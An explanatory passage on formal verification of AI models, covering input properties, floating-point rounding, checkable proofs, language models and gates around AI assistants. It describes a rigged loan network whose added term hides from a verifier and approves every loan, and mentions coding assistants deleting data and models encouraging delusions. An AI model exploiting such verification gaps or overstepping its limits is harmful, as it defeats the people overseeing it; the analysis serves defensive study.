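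To include this picture, a box around the clear one must let each pixel change by up to 0.35. But the box then also contains a picture with letters at 0.55 and a background at 0.45, and fog never makes the letters lighter than the background. A network could fail on that picture and still read the sign correctly in any fog. A proof for a smaller box would not cover this fog.

The verifier can instead search only over t, from 0.5 to 1. Each pixel is a linear function of t, so an extra first layer can compute the foggy picture. This is the same technique as adding a layer that generates two people from their shared features. A more realistic model, in which distant objects fade more than near ones, would need a distance for each pixel and a relaxation for the exponential function that relates distance to t.

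The proof covers only the effects that the formula models, so it does not cover droplets on the lens or headlights reflected by the fog. It also applies only to the photograph that the verifier started from.

No simple formula describes all the ways a road sign can look worn, tilted or partly hidden. A developer can instead train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and connect its output to the classifier. The verifier then treats the two networks as one and searches over the generator's inputs. The search may cover a dozen numbers instead of thousands of pixels, but the combined network has more layers, which usually makes the bounds looser.

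A proof about the combined network covers exactly the pictures that the generator can produce. If a country introduces a new sign after the developer has trained the generator, the proof probably does not cover it. The generator may also produce an unreadable blur where it should produce a stop sign, and the classifier's failure to recognise that blur is not a fault.

One way to test the generator is to take photographs it was not trained on and find the closest match it can produce for each. Suppose that for 98% of them, no pixel differs from the match by more than 0.05. If the verifier allows changes of 0.05 around every generated picture, the proof covers that 98%. But the 98% is an estimate from a sample, so the guarantee for real roads is again statistical.

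Meaning is easier to express in a property of the outputs than in one of the inputs, because the output classes have names. Flinkow and colleagues describe a constraint on the combined probability of the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Training with it can make a network more likely to mistake a man for a boy than for a bicycle. The constraint does not require a definition of what a person looks like, but it does require correctly labelled training pictures.

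### When the deployed computer rounds

Many verifiers round their bounds outwards so that rounding errors cannot make them too tight. This keeps the proof valid for the exact function, but the deployed model may compute a different one. Szász and colleagues illustrate this with the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in double precision. The format cannot represent 2^53 + 1, so a computer that works from left to right gets 0 if it rounds that value down to 2^53. If it subtracts 2^53 from 2^53 before adding 1, it gets the correct answer, 1.

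A verifier that subtracts first would compute an interval from 1 to 1, which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that the other computer returns. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, since it would also give 1.

The order of operations can change between runs because modern hardware performs many of them in parallel. Szász and colleagues therefore define the deployed output as the set of all values that can occur, and require a proof to cover the whole set. They know of no verifier that does this when the order can vary. They also cite work in which changing the order of operations was enough to create adversarial examples.

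An attacker can exploit the difference between exact and computer arithmetic. Suppose a network computes the loan model's sum, and someone adds the term 10 × (1 − s), where s is 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In exact arithmetic, s is 1 and the term is 0, so every proof about the original model still holds. But if a computer rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, it gets s = 0, so every sum rises by 10 and every applicant gets a loan.

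*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a scenario in which a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier, and the supplier manipulates the network to hide its lack of robustness.

Without an attacker, rounding errors are usually small, but they can still decide a borderline case. In double precision, adding 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 from left to right gives slightly more than 0.6, but adding the last two numbers first gives 0.6. If these were leaf values and the cut-off were 0.6, the order of addition would determine whether the applicant got a loan.

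For tree ensembles, a safety margin can account for rounding errors that depend on the order of addition. For 100 trees with leaf values between −1 and 1, stored and added in single precision, a standard bound limits the rounding error in the sum to 0.0006 in any order. If the verifier proves that the exact sum stays at least 0.001 below the cut-off, the computed sum will also be below the cut-off. However, the verifier can no longer prove properties that hold by less than this margin.

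Neural networks need a larger margin because each layer can amplify errors from the previous one. Very large weights, like the constants in the rigged loan network, can make the required margin too large to be useful.

Another remedy is for the verifier to model the exact sequence of rounded operations in the deployed program, but the developer must then guarantee that sequence on every computer, which may rule out faster parallel methods. Alternatively, the developer can use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total does not exceed the largest number the format can hold. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible route to proofs that hold for deployed networks. But converting a network to fixed-point numbers can change its outputs and reduce its accuracy, so the developer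 has to test and verify the converted network.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier may also have bugs, like those that caused some of the wrong answers in the 2026 verification competition. Users don't need to trust the verifier if it outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check.

The record for the claim that no sum in the loan model exceeds 5 would consist of the split at age 30 and the best reachable leaves on each side, which add up to 4 on one side and 3 on the other. The checker confirms that the two parts cover the domain, that no better leaf is reachable in either part, and that the additions are correct. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the split.

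A record for a neural network can include the multipliers that prove each case. For the impossible case in the earlier two-unit example, adding the conditions −x ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0 gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false. The verifier may have needed a long search to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to do the addition. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier can't make it accept a false proof.

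Many SAT solvers, which work on formulas with only true-or-false variables, can already write such records. Gisolfi's tool translates tree ensembles into these formulas, so the same approach could work for them.

The main drawback is the length of the record, which can grow exponentially because it needs an entry for every region that the search ruled out. A checker also confirms only the statement it is given. If that statement assumes exact arithmetic, the checker will accept a correct proof about the rigged loan network, even though the deployed network approves every loan application.

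### Language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even a 20-word sentence has about 95 trillion variants if each word can stay the same or be replaced with one of four synonyms.

If each word in a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with any of four synonyms, there are about 95 trillion possible sentences. The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so a verifier can enclose each word and its synonyms in a box. A proof over all 20 boxes covers every one of these sentences. But the boxes also contain vectors that do not correspond to any word, so the proof may fail even if none of the sentences is a counterexample.

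Other methods represent a whole sentence as a single vector and verify a region around it. Flinkow and colleagues warn that this region may contain no other valid sentence, in which case the proof covers only the original. In the competition's sentence benchmark, the networks receive 30 numbers per sentence. A separate program computes these numbers from the text, and the proof does not cover that program.

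The architecture of transformers, the networks behind most language models, adds to the difficulty. Transformers combine information from different parts of the input using an operation called attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on their product are a + b − 1 and −a − b − 1. Both equal −1 when a and b are 0, although the product is 0. The errors in such bounds build up over many multiplications and layers.

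Even for the small vision transformers in the 2026 competition, the best verifier left more than a third of the queries unresolved. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large as those transformers. It also generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a property of a 200-token answer involves 200 successive runs of the model.

Most properties that people want also lack a formula. Gisolfi's tool for tree ensembles cannot express even an abstract physical concept such as the conservation of mass. Vidal and Ferry list failures of recent AI systems, including coding assistants causing catastrophic data loss and language models encouraging delusional behaviour. A developer can describe at least part of the data loss in terms of commands and files, but there is no comparable description of encouraging delusional behaviour.

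### Can guarantees extend to general AI systems?

Even if verifying a large language model is infeasible, supporters of formal guarantees may not need to verify it. A small program, or gate, can stand between the model and the outside world and let through only actions that satisfy a formal rule. For example, a gate might let a coding assistant delete files only in one folder. The proof is then about the gate, which programmers can keep simple enough to verify, and the proof holds whatever actions the model proposes.

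For more complicated outputs, the model could supply its own proof. Suppose an assistant writes a program to sort a list and attaches a proof that the program always returns the same items in the right order. Finding the proof may be difficult, but a small checker can confirm it. If the proof is wrong, the checker rejects it and nobody runs the program. A more capable model could prove more of its work correct, so on this view guarantees could become easier to obtain as AI improves.

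Sceptics can reply that the formal rule is only a substitute for what people want. An assistant confined to a permitted folder can still delete the only copy of a company's accounts there. A rule against harmful deletions would need a definition of harm. For actions with physical or social effects, it would also need a model of how the world responds, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model. A gate that blocks every action not proven harmless would be safe, but it would also block most useful work.

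The supporters have the better argument when a simple rule can prevent the damage without any judgement about harm. For example, a gate can save a copy of every file before the assistant changes or deletes it, so the company can always recover its accounts.

The sceptics have the better argument about conversation. A gate can check only the text, but whether a sentence encourages a delusion depends on who reads it and what they already believe. A developer could train a second model to detect harmful answers and use its score as the objective. But even a complete proof would then show only that the second model flags none of the answers, and any harmful answer it failed to detect would count as safe.
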